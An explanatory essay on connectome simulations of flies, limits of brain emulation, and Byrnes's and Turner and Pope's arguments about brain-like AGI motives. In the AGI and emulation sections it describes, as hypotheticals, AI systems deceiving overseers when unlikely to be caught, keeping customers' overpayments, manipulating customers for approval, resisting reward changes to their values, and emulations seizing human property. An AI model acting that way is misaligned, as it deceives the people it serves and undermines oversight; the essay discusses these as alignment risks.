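Eon Systems compares its method to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable engineering shortcut, but a real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from its brain to its body, and they work in groups. Eon used only a few of them, and the controllers that move the legs could already produce walking.

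The missing plasticity may matter most for anyone hoping to learn about minds from such a model. A real fly's response to sugar depends on whether it has eaten, whether it has mated and what has happened to it before. Eon's fly forms no memory of a slice of virtual banana, however often it visits. It has a feeding reflex, but no hunger that eating could reduce. Much of what we would want to predict about a person, including habits, moods and grudges, depends on the kinds of change that Eon left out.

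The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported the criticism that followed. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at HHMI Janelia and one of the researchers behind the visual model, said that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. He said that without more details from Eon, it was unclear whether its model was any more accurate than a random one. Shiu largely accepted the point. He agreed that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead. The article also states that Eon joined the parts using deep reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training. Eon gives a slightly different account, saying that it adapted walking controllers others had already trained and chose the links between brain and body by hand.

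The criticism doesn't undermine the earlier feeding and grooming experiments, which tested the brain model without a body. But Eon's video adds little to them, because three rules could probably produce much the same video without a brain model: "groom if dusty, eat if touching sugar, otherwise walk towards food".

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington released *The digital sphinx* (2026), which directly demonstrates how misleading lifelike behaviour can be. They joined a simulated fly body to the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs, and moves by wriggling.

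The team fed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, pairing them at random, so a worm neuron that detects smells might receive the angle of a fly's knee. The activity then spread through the worm's wiring to its motor neurons, and a separate artificial neural network converted their activity into forces on the fly's six legs. The team trained only this last network, not the worm connectome, using deep reinforcement learning that rewarded movements like those of real flies.

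The model, which linked a worm's connectome to a fly's legs, walked very much like a fly, with realistic joint angles and well-coordinated legs. Brunton and colleagues call it scientifically meaningless because nobody could learn anything about worms or flies from it. All the learning took place in the network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs. The connectome only supplied that network with varied activity, and they argue that a randomly connected network would have worked as well. In an assessment published with the paper, the journal *eLife* called the evidence for the main claim solid but asked for more extensive analyses.

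Lifelike walking is good evidence that a simulated brain is accurate only if an inaccurate one would probably have walked less well. Suppose that, after training, an accurate model walks convincingly 95% of the time and an inaccurate one 90% of the time. An observer who watched one of them walk would learn almost nothing about which it was. Training on the behaviour makes this problem worse because it is meant to produce that behaviour whether or not the model is accurate.

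The Ir94e result is much better evidence because nobody tuned the model to produce it, and most wrong models would not have predicted it. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that the sphinx points to a useful control, in which researchers replace the real connectome with a random one and see whether the behaviour persists. The shuffled simulations of feeding were a test of this kind, and the behaviour almost disappeared in them.

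The same concern would apply to an emulated human whose builders used machine learning to fill gaps in the scan. If they trained it until it talked like the original person, its conversation would no longer be good evidence that the rest of the copy was accurate.

### The male connectome and the fly that played Doom

The map behind Eon's fly covers a female's brain but not her nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, October 2025) presented a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together. Januszewski and Jain, two of the Google researchers involved, announced the map's full publication in *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) and called it the largest brain map to date.

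Reports about fly brains give different neuron counts partly because they refer to different maps. The new male map has more than 166,000 neurons because it includes the nerve cord, as Live Science notes, while the finished female map has about 140,000 in the brain alone. Shiu and colleagues simulated 127,400 because they used an earlier version of the female map and included only the neurons that people had proofread by then. Eon Systems says the same model has approximately 140,000 neurons, which seems to be the size of the finished map. The 127,400 neurons are still a little over 90% of the brain, and 90% is the threshold that Zanichelli and colleagues set for calling a model "whole brain".

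Within days, hobbyists were connecting the male fly's brain to video games. Gizmodo (2026) described one project in which each frame of the shooting game *Doom* stimulates the fly's sensory neurons, and the resulting activity controls the game. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons to encourage learning. In another, the fly's brain played *Super Mario 64*, and Mario repeatedly bumped into walls.

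In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the projects whose source code he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. The title refers to a demonstration of a system playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Its creator acknowledged that the system had overtrained on one piece of music and couldn't play others, which suggests that it had largely memorised a sequence of movements and barely used what it saw. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects, which either trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as in the digital sphinx, or used training to change its connection strengths.

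The *Doom* project's dopamine signal illustrates why learning is hard to simulate from a connectome alone. Stimulating a dopamine neuron teaches a fly something only if certain synapses then change in the right way. The connectome shows where the synapses are but not the rule by which they change, so a programmer has to supply one.

Still, Mineault thinks the nerve cord could be very important for simulation. Eon had to use ready-made controllers partly because the female map stopped at the neck. With the nerve cord mapped, modellers can try to run signals from the brain through the fly's own leg circuits. If such a model walked without being trained to, that would be much stronger evidence than Eon's video. As of September 2026, Mineault considered a working loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

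### How far flies are from mice and people

Success with flies may not carry over to mammals, even with equally good maps. Mineault points out that fly brains vary little between individuals and that their wiring largely determines the fly's behavior. Much more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex. If Cannell is right that the cortex starts out as a general learning system, a map of one person's cortex would be useful mainly for the information that experience had stored in its synapses. The fly models don't test whether anyone can read such information from a connectome, since they give every synapse the same strength or infer the strengths from the task.

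The worm *C. elegans* is another reason for caution. Researchers published its first connectome in 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations now reproduce some of its basic behaviours. Yet Shiu and colleagues cite recent experiments in which the worm's wiring poorly predicted how activity spreads between its neurons, apparently because many signals travel outside the synapses. The wiring of a smaller brain is therefore not necessarily more informative, even though it is easier to map.

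The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons, close to the number in a fly's whole brain, and 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as the fly map. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at that price, mapping a human brain would cost trillions of dollars.

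Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, consider the shortage of data about living brains a more basic problem. No one has recorded at least 90% of an animal's neurons at the same time with single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, half of a worm's nervous system and 1% of a mouse's brain. Most recordings last minutes or hours, and the most common method is too slow to detect individual spikes in many neurons. Scientists rarely have a map and good recordings from the same animal. When they do, the map usually lacks the molecular information needed to make full use of it.

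This gap will probably widen. Researchers can preserve a dead brain and take years to image it, but they have to record a living one while it works, through tissue that blocks light and can hold only a limited number of electrodes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose studying small animals in enough detail to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then using those rules to turn maps of mammalian brains into working simulations. The plan is sensible, but it depends on the rules being similar enough across species, and researchers would still have to check them in mammals, where the recordings are poorest.

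Researchers can also model part of a mouse's brain without a wiring diagram. They show the mouse films while recording from its visual cortex, train a neural network to predict each neuron's response, and test the network on films it wasn't trained on. Such a model can stand in very well for the recorded neurons in visual experiments. But Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often fit many different internal mechanisms, just as the motion task did in the fly. To tell these mechanisms apart, experimenters have to interfere with neurons and see what changes. The model also wouldn't help predict whether the mouse will run from a cat, because it only covers how the visual cortex responds to films.

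Stanford University's project, announced in November 2026, applies a similar idea to people. Researchers plan to record about 140 hours of data from each volunteer. In the first of ten planned rounds, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, focus on parts of them, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. One type of scanner will locate brain activity to within about a millimetre, and another will time it to the millisecond. Private donors are paying for the work, and Stanford has not disclosed how much. The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and how useful its results would be to science.

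The boldest part of the plan is what the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute calls its "super-resolution" hypothesis. The team proposes that a model constrained to match both kinds of scan and the volunteers' behaviour will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can measure, rivalling recordings from electrodes inside the brain. Combining the two scans should rule out many wrong models. But a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains thousands of neurons, and a great many patterns of activity among them would produce the same readings on both scanners. In the fly, networks with the correct wiring for every neuron still made different predictions about what some of those neurons did.

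The Stanford team plans to test its model on new conditions and on other groups' data, and to compare it with simpler models. The model could predict scans well in those tests even if its finer details were wrong. Researchers could check those details against recordings from patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, but only in the few small areas where doctors have placed the electrodes.

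## Could an AI learn as the brain does but lack human motives?

Eon's simulated fly had a feeding reflex but no hunger. Steven Byrnes thinks engineers could leave a similar gap in a machine as capable as a person if they copied the parts of the brain that learn but omitted most of the parts that make people care about one another. The machine would understand kindness but have no inclination to be kind.

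Byrnes first made this case in 2022, in an online series about brain-like AGI, and revised the series in January 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do any intellectual work people can.) His argument depends on the division between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, which he also used against Cannell.

### How the two subsystems work together

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), Byrnes says that part of a brain learns from scratch if its signals start out no more useful to the animal than random ones and improve only as the animal learns. A new flash drive also fits the definition, because it holds nothing useful until someone writes to it. He thinks more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, chiefly the cortex, the striatum beneath it and the cerebellum at the back of the head. These parts make up the learning subsystem.

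Genes still shape this subsystem a great deal. They set the rules by which connections change, the large-scale wiring between regions, and how quickly each region learns. But according to the theory, they supply no knowledge, so the cortex begins with no information about faces, snakes or fairness.

The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, at the base of the brain. Genes build specific reactions into it, so it is useful from birth. Mice, for example, apparently have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when it detects a dark shape growing larger overhead, which is often a bird. A mouse's visual cortex may also learn to recognise birds. But as Byrnes explains in *Two subsystems* (2026), genes couldn't connect that knowledge to an escape circuit in advance, because which cortical neurons come to represent birds depends on the mouse's experience. He concludes that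 the brain needs a second, cruder visual system that doesn't have to learn what to look for.

Reinforcement learning connects the two subsystems. Suppose a hungry child tastes cake for the first time. The steering subsystem detects the sugar and sends a reward signal, and the learning subsystem attaches value to whatever the child was thinking about just beforehand, such as the look of the cake. The next time the child sees a cake, the idea of eating it is appealing, and the child starts planning how to get some. If cake stopped producing the reward, the appeal would fade.

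In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes calls the circuit that sends the reward an innate drive and the learned attraction a desire. People probably have dozens of innate drives, but they can have any number of desires. For example, nobody has an innate drive to get out of debt, because the concept of debt isn't built into the hypothalamus. People learn what debt is, and on this theory they want to escape it only because they connect it, perhaps through several steps, with something that an innate drive rewards or punishes.

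Animals that learn in the same way can therefore behave very differently. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a human brainstem rewards high social status, so their broadly similar cortexes learn to do different things.

### Competence without compassion

Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur who develops theories of the cortex, divides the brain in much the same way. In his view, greed and self-preservation come from outside the cortex, so an artificial cortex would have no goals of its own and, by itself, would be about as dangerous as a map. Byrnes agrees about the cortex by itself, but points out that developers would connect it to some source of reward so that it did useful work. Its aims would then depend on the rewards they chose.

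Byrnes sorts possible drives into three groups. The first contains drives that are probably necessary for intelligence, such as curiosity. Without it, a system that began with no knowledge might never explore enough to acquire any. The second contains all other human drives, including hunger, the fear of spiders, and the drives behind affection, guilt and a sense of fairness. The third contains drives that no animal has ever had, such as a drive to increase the balance of a particular bank account.

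He expects developers to combine an artificial cortex with curiosity and something like the bank-balance drive. Any programmer can write code that rewards a rising balance, but nobody knows how the brain produces compassion, and a developer who only wants a capable system doesn't need to find out. Some research already treats learning as a separate problem from motivation. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, sets three tests for a theory of cortical learning: it must describe a powerful general-purpose learning method, known circuits must be able to carry it out, and it must explain in detail how each mechanism works. A theory could pass all three without explaining human motives such as compassion.

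A weak system with the bank-balance drive would probably earn money in the ways its makers had in mind, but a more capable one might borrow heavily or hack into the bank's website. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that this is normal for systems that plan by searching for whatever actions best achieve a goal, because the search ignores anything the goal leaves out. Harmless-sounding goals have the same problem. For example, if overseers punish an AI whenever they catch it lying, they teach it to avoid getting caught.

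Byrnes compares such a system to a high-functioning sociopath, someone who is able and often successful but cares little about other people. He says the ones he has known understood language, science and themselves, and could carry out elaborate plans. They could also correctly say what was fair or honourable, but this didn't motivate them. He infers that compassion doesn't come automatically with intelligence.

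### Where the sociopath comparison breaks down

The comparison is good evidence that intelligence can exist without concern for others, but we can't infer much from it about what the machine would be like.

Byrnes accepts that sociopaths have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. He suspects that their brains contain the same circuits as everyone else's, but with some almost inactive. So sociopaths show that a person can be clever with weak or unusual social drives, but not that a learner with none would become as clever. The human brainstem seems to draw a newborn's attention to faces and speech. Without this, a child might learn much less from other people, and Byrnes thinks AGI may need something similar, at least early in training.

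A sociopath's other motives are also human. Byrnes notes that the most destructive sociopaths sometimes improve when others appeal to their interest in staying out of prison, while lessons in empathy have only made some of them better at faking it. A machine that cared only about a bank balance would not fear prison for its own sake or enjoy humiliating anyone. It might be more patient and even-tempered than any human criminal. Eth's suggestion to screen emulations with psychiatric methods would make little sense for such a machine, because psychiatrists would look for signs of human antisocial drives that it never had.

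### Is the division real?

Byrnes's evidence that most of the brain starts without knowledge is respectable but mostly indirect. Some specialists in infancy think that structures below the cortex control most of what newborns do, as his theory requires. But experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Babies stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may not be imitating when they do it in response to an adult, though two well-known books state that they are. Byrnes adds that a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn, and that some learning may happen in the womb.

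He also cites the similarity of the cortex across regions. Regions that handle vision, language and planning differ in some details, but they look more like adjusted versions of one method than separate methods. A general learning method would explain how such similar tissue can do such different jobs, and how the rerouted ferret cortex came to process vision.

His most specific argument concerns cells that mix incoming signals in many different combinations. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. The human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify every connection, and in flies the equivalent connections differ even between genetically identical individuals. If the mixing is partly random, the cells that receive the results must learn which combinations are informative before they can use them. This is a strong argument about the cerebellum, but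 it doesn't show that the whole cortex lacks innate knowledge.

Many scientists disagree with Byrnes. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think the cortex contains specialised innate machinery. Others compare it to a neural network that evolution has already partly trained. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how many facts he has explained by assuming his theory. That deserves some weight, but an inventive advocate can make a flexible theory fit many facts whether or not it is true.

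The steering subsystem also changes with experience. A circuit in the hypothalamus makes a mouse that keeps winning fights more aggressive. A rat that repeatedly runs dangerously short of salt develops a stronger appetite for it. The superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that directs the eyes towards sights and sounds, can correct itself when an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes replies that these circuits adjust a few settings, whereas the cortex can learn almost anything. He accepts that there could be cases in between.

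Damage to a learning region can alter social feelings too. Byrnes mentions SM, a woman who has no amygdala and almost no negative social emotions. He assigns most of the amygdala's functions to the learning subsystem, where it links learned ideas to innate reactions. If he is right, human social feelings depend on both subsystems, and a developer couldn't reproduce them by copying the hypothalamus alone.

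The evidence that the hypothalamus contains social drives is more direct. *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis* describes two groups of neurons in mice that work rather like hunger and fullness. One group becomes active when a mouse is alone and produces the urge to seek company. The other becomes active when the mouse rejoins its companions and produces social satisfaction. The mice needed touch to satisfy the urge. The experiments used a strain that is unusually sensitive to isolation, so the effect may be weaker in other mice, but the finding fits Byrnes's theory well. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) adds that other hypothalamic cell groups in rodents control aggression and parenting.

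Compassion requires more than wanting company, though. A lonely mouse only needs to detect another mouse, while a compassionate person has to work out that someone is unhappy, perhaps from a letter, and then feel bad about it. Byrnes tries to explain how the brain does this in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). His first example is fear of spiders. The brainstem has a crude detector that raises an alarm at small scuttling things, and the learning subsystem gradually learns which ideas go with that alarm. Eventually the words "there's one behind you" can set it off with no spider in sight.

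He proposes that seeing or hearing people trains a similar signal, which then also fires when someone only thinks about a person. The signal briefly turns attention away from the state of one's own body. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is therefore likely to be the other person's, and the steering subsystem can reward or punish it. A friend's pleasure is rewarding, and so is an enemy's suffering.

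Byrnes is confident about the spider part but calls the specific social circuits "much more new and speculative". No one has found the signal he describes. A reader of *Social drives 2* (2025) objected that a wish for approval can explain why people keep punishing people who break a social rule, but not why anyone started. Byrnes answered that such habits could begin for non-social reasons and become social later.

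His warning about AI doesn't depend on most of this anatomy being right. Even if the brain's boundary between learning and steering is very untidy, programmers could still write a general learning method and choose its rewards separately, as they already do when they train the same program to play either chess or Go. The warning would fail only if a system needed human social drives to reach human-level competence, and so far the evidence on that is mainly about unusual people.

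### The same learner with two different rewards

Suppose a company makes two copies of a brain-like learner. Each has the same code, learns from the same books and films, and runs a small online shop. The first gets a reward when it has company and when people seem pleased with it. The second gets a reward only when its shop's bank balance rises.

On most days, an observer might not be able to tell the two apart. Both answer politely, the first because politeness earns approval and the second because it brings in customers. But if no one visits for a month, the first starts looking for someone to talk to, a little like an isolated mouse, while the second cares about the lost sales but doesn't miss anyone.

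One day, a customer accidentally pays $100 too much and doesn't notice. Both learners know that the customer would want the money back and that most people would call it dishonest to keep it. The money learner estimates that returning it would bring in $20 of future business through goodwill. Keeping it would gain $100, but would cost $1,000 in lost business if the customer found out. If the chance of discovery is *p*, keeping the money is worth

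$100 − ($1,000 × *p*)

This is more than $20 whenever *p* is below 8%, so the money learner keeps the money if it thinks the chance of discovery is lower than that and returns it otherwise. Someone who saw it return several overpayments might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it was honest.

The approval learner is not necessarily better. If its reward depends only on signs that a customer is pleased, an undiscovered theft doesn't reduce that reward. It might even overcharge people on purpose so that they thank it for correcting the bill.

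Byrnes thinks people differ from this simple approval-seeker because a thought alone can produce a reward. Someone who realises an hour later, while alone, that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels pleased then. Similarly, imagining the customer's disappointment can feel bad even if the customer will never find out. Rewarding a machine only for being liked would leave this feature out, but if engineers reproduced it, the approval learner would have a reason to return the money even with no risk of being caught.

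### Turner and Pope's case for learned values

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two AI alignment researchers, accept much of Byrnes's picture, including simple innate rewards and a cortex that mostly learns. But they think human values form mainly through learning, and that this process should tell us a lot about how trained AI systems come to value things. In their account, known as shard theory, a person's values are many learned tendencies that grew out of past rewards, and each influences decisions in certain situations. For example, a child who enjoys a grandmother's company comes to care about the grandmother, rather than about reward signals. This then affects where the child goes and what the child learns next.

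People can act to keep rewards from changing their values. Many people who have never tried heroin avoid it because they expect it would be very rewarding and would change what they want. If reward alone determined what people value, these people should be eager to try it.

People are also the only examples we have of highly intelligent learners that care about others, so Turner and Pope think researchers should study how people come to care before deciding that the same process can't work in AI. To the objection that human kindness is too unreliable to build on, they reply that aeroplanes can lift a ton using the same aerodynamic principles as birds, even though no bird can. The analogy is a fair reason to look for the principles of human kindness, but engineers can't use them until someone finds them.

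In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope distinguishes learning within a lifetime from evolution. What an individual learns is lost at death, so evolution can pass information to the next generation only through genes. Pope therefore argues that training an AI is more like the growth of one person's values over a lifetime than the evolution of the species.

Byrnes answers that learning needs something to start from. If MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind, always received a reward of zero, it would make random moves forever and would not "start fighting for justice". He also argues that a cortex alone can learn only what the world is like, and that no number of such facts can establish what ought to happen. These are good replies to anyone who thinks morality comes from reason alone, but they don't answer Turner and Pope, who agree that people begin with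 innate rewards.

His more relevant claim is that rewards continue to matter after values have formed. Suppose the company switches its approval learner to the money-only reward after several years. Under the simplest textbook learning rule, the value *V* that it places on pleasing a customer changes each time according to

new *V* = *V* + *a* × (*r* − *V*)

where *r* is the reward it receives and *a* is how fast it learns. If *V* starts at 10, *a* is 0.1 and pleasing customers no longer brings any reward, *V* falls to 9 after one occasion and about 1.2 after twenty. This is roughly what Byrnes expects, since he says in *Social drives 1* that people unlearn desires that stop predicting reward.

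Turner and Pope's account suggests that if the learner already cared about its customers and understood what the change would do to it, it might object or avoid the experiences that would wear its concern away. Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks a machine could make its early desires permanent more easily than a person could, because code is easier to alter than a brain.

One experiment gives the learning view some support. USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, reported that volunteers came to care more about someone after researchers linked that person's happiness to rewards for the volunteers, and that the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. But the volunteers already had human social drives, which might have sustained the new attachment. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a learner without those drives, and they can't ethically raise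 a person to lack them.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both would want to know a system's rewards and history before predicting its behaviour, and both reject the idea that a clever learner will become kind whatever its rewards are. They disagree about how precisely engineers need to copy the human rewards, and how long good values would last without them.

### Giving a machine human social instincts

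Byrnes sees two ways to avoid building a sociopath. In the "controlled" approach, developers decide what the AI should want, such as to do what its supervisor asks, and try to give it exactly that motive. In the "social-instinct" approach, they work out which innate drives make people care about one another and build something similar into the AI. They wouldn't know its exact goals in advance, but they would trust it because they understood the drives behind those goals.

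He recommends research on both approaches, partly because developers could combine them, but he has become much more pessimistic about the controlled one. People are highly intelligent and sometimes good, but there is no example in nature of a highly intelligent creature whose motives someone else chose.

A loving upbringing may not be enough to make an AI kind if its developers skip the neuroscience. Byrnes points out that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, and that this often ends in serious injuries. Affection helps a human child become kind because the child already has drives that respond to it. Upbringing also loses some of its influence with time. Grown-up children often drop habits their parents worked hard to teach, and a brain-like AI would likewise go on learning after it left its makers.

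He thinks upbringing has some influence. Terrible orphanages do lasting damage, and people from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life. He thinks raising an AI in a loving family would probably work if it already had the right social instincts, but might be too slow. A brain-like AI running at 1,000 times human speed could have 20 years of experience in a week, unless it had to keep waiting for people to speak. Developers in a hurry might let it learn about people mostly from videos.

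In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers which human instincts to include in an AI. He would leave out the rewards that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights. He would keep "sympathy reward", which makes it pleasant when a friend is happy, and "approval reward", which makes it pleasant when a friend thinks well of you.

A powerful AI motivated only by sympathy might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin to make them feel good. In people, approval reward restrains sympathy by leading them to take pride in being honest and respecting others' wishes, so most would refuse to drug an unhappy friend even if they were sure it would work. Byrnes suspects that some range of settings would let sympathy matter without overwhelming everything else, but he doesn't know what those settings are.

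Copying both drives accurately might still not be enough. An AI could extend its sympathy to the wrong things, spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears or ignoring people altogether. It could also behave well only when it might be caught misbehaving. Byrnes noticed this problem in himself, because when he is tempted to lie, he pictures being found out and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AI could often be sure that nobody would find out.

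Byrnes takes pride in being truthful, and he traces that pride to how much he dislikes feeling confused and enjoys understanding things. He decided that fear of discovery wasn't his main reason for being honest, since he doesn't mind annoying people when he's confident he's right. He suggests building a similar dislike of confusion into an AI, hoping it would also come to take pride in honesty. An AI that learned honesty by trying to please a particular person might only learn to seem honest, because that is easier and earns the same approval. Byrnes thinks pride in honesty could survive even if the AI became far more powerful than the people around it, but only in certain designs, and he hasn't yet worked out how to build one.

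## Would an emulated person go on behaving like the original?

A team that copied a whole brain accurately would not need to solve Byrnes's problem of building human drives, because it would copy the drives along with the memories and habits. An accurate, unedited copy of one particular person is therefore the strongest case for the analogy with human minds.

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) assumes that an emulated person inherits the original's traits and then leads a separate life, shaped by its own experiences. If so, the copy should at first be about as predictable as the original was. How long that lasts depends on what happens to the copy, which could have many experiences that no person has ever had.

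### A relatively known quantity

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon calls emulations a "relatively known quantity" compared with other AI. A copied person starts out with values inside the human range, while a designed mind could have values far outside it. Having values in that range doesn't make an emulation safe, which Salamon illustrates with a picture of marching soldiers.

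What friends, colleagues and doctors had learned about a named person over several decades would also apply to a copy of that person, at least at first.

Software also allows a test that no psychologist can run on a living person. A firm that wanted to know whether an emulated accountant would report a colleague's fraud could start 1,000 copies from the same saved state, each meeting the situation for the first time. A living accountant would remember the first test when taking it again. If 930 copies reported the fraud, the firm could estimate the chance at 93%, give or take about two percentage points. The runs would have to differ slightly, perhaps in the colleague's wording, because a program with no random element always does the same thing given the same starting state and inputs.

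Rare behaviour is harder to rule out. If none of the 1,000 copies steals anything, the true rate of theft could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a firm then put 10,000 copies to work, about 30 of them might steal.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes combining staged situations like this one with direct observation of the emulation's software. Salamon suggests that operators who repeatedly tested a copy, then gave it a carefully limited role, could get more predictable behaviour than from any free individual. She adds that moral objections might prevent this. If emulations can suffer, running a frightening test 1,000 times would mean frightening 1,000 people.

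The results would hold for the saved state and for situations like the staged ones. Staging a scene with colleagues is hard because they must be convincing too, and might have to be emulations themselves. The copy may also guess that it is in a test. The economist Robin Hanson expects emulations in any unusual situation to suspect this, and to be especially loyal as a result. That loyalty would help operators as long as real emergencies also looked like possible tests, but operators couldn't infer from it what a copy would do once it had good evidence that an emergency was real.

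### Circumstances without a human precedent

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect that leaving a biological body behind could change a person's personality, needs, desires and goals, even if the copying went perfectly. People who lose their sight or the use of their legs usually remain recognisable to their families, which is some reassurance. But an emulated person would lose their whole biological body, and would also learn that they are now software.

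Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* raises the worry that uploads might have different emotions because their mental hardware is different. As with Mandelbaum's doubts about consciousness, such a difference would change behaviour only if the copy were inaccurate.

Speed may be the biggest change. To an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human brain, a ten-second pause in a human's speech would last nearly three hours. Unless it slowed down, it could barely talk with its old friends, so it would either live among other fast emulations or be very much alone. Psychological research suggests that long isolation usually harms people.

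A fast emulation would also soon be older than any human has ever been. At 1,000 times human speed, it would go through 200 years of experience in 73 days. Hanson expects brains to grow inflexible as they adapt to one environment, and thinks emulations would have to retire within a few subjective centuries because younger ones would outcompete them. This is a sensible guess from how people and other complex systems age, but nobody has any data on a person of 200. An operator who relied on the original's good character would need it to last far longer than any human has lived.

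After a reset, the operators remember every previous conversation with the copy, but the copy remembers none of them. The operators could try a hundred ways of persuading it to accept a task, restore it after each failure, and use only the one that worked. To outsiders, the copy would then seem more agreeable than the original ever was, although its personality had not changed.

Knowledge of the original may be a poor guide to how an emulation would use power, because most people have never had the chance to control anything important without supervision. If a copy of a modest schoolteacher could run at high speed and command thousands of duplicates, the schoolteacher's life would provide no evidence of how the copy would behave. Rerunning the copy in a simulated position of power might provide some evidence, if the copy believed the simulation was real.

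### Hanson's forecasts

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is the most detailed attempt to work out how people would behave under these conditions. Hanson assumes that emulations, which he calls "ems", are cheap, that owners can copy them and run them at different speeds, and that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a few tweaks. He then works out what standard results from economics, psychology and other fields imply for ems, and combines the answers into a single scenario. When he has to choose between assumptions, he picks the most likely or the simplest, and he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that a future scenario is worth a book if it has at least a one percent chance of happening.

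Hanson forecasts that wages would fall close to the cost of running an emulation. Whenever a worker earned more than the hardware cost, someone could profit by making another copy, and each new copy would push wages down. He thinks that 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs, plus 1,000 useful tweaks, would bring almost all wages to within roughly a factor of four of that cost. This forecast depends little on psychology, because it would hold for almost any worker that was cheap to copy.

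Hanson also predicts that copies of the same person, a "clan", would trust one another more than families or identical twins do now. This extends a human pattern beyond the closest relationships anyone has had. It seems plausible, but two copies of an ambitious person might want the same job or the same spouse. He expects clans to keep their members from competing or arguing, which suggests he doesn't think their trust would last without effort.

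Hanson's prediction about short-lived copies has the least evidence from humans behind it. He thinks most work would fall to "spurs", copies that begin at the start of a working day and end or retire by its close. He expects emulations to regard a spur's end as choosing not to remember part of themselves, rather than as a death. Shulman compares it to waking up with no memory of a night's drinking. But the person who wakes up is the same one who drank, whereas a different copy carries on after a spur ends.

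Philosophers are divided even on the easier case of a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. The question was only about someone who is replaced by a successor, as Shulman says, but a spur's day of experience has no successor.

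Hanson could still be right about how spurs would behave, because employers would presumably copy people who didn't mind being spurs. His forecast would then be about whom employers choose, and we could learn little from it about people in general.

In a 2016 review of the book for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan used this to object to the whole method. He pointed out that Hanson reasons from what humans typically do, while also saying that only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans would be copied. Caplan asked why owners wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If they did, he argued, most of Hanson's details would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

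Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people have already varied a great deal in how hard they work and how much they submit. Between 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. He thinks the best comparison for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not known for being docile. Caplan also expected owners to motivate emulations with pain, as Stalin motivated his nuclear scientists with fear. Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to help only with routine, physical work.

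Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. According to Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan judged them 80% wrong, while Hanson counted 63% from the same details and said that half of those errors depended on Caplan's assumption that emulations would be literally robot-like. Five pages marked by one critic can't measure a book's accuracy, but the exercise shows how much the book's predictions depend on who gets copied. Caplan's objection is serious for forecasts about a population of emulations, but it doesn't apply to predictions about a copy of a named person, because we know who was copied.

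Caplan had another objection, which concerns speed. Hanson hopes that emulations would leave humans their property, much as workers today leave retired people theirs. Caplan supposed that each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing it. If a calendar year holds about 100 of their generations, the chance of a seizure within the year is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

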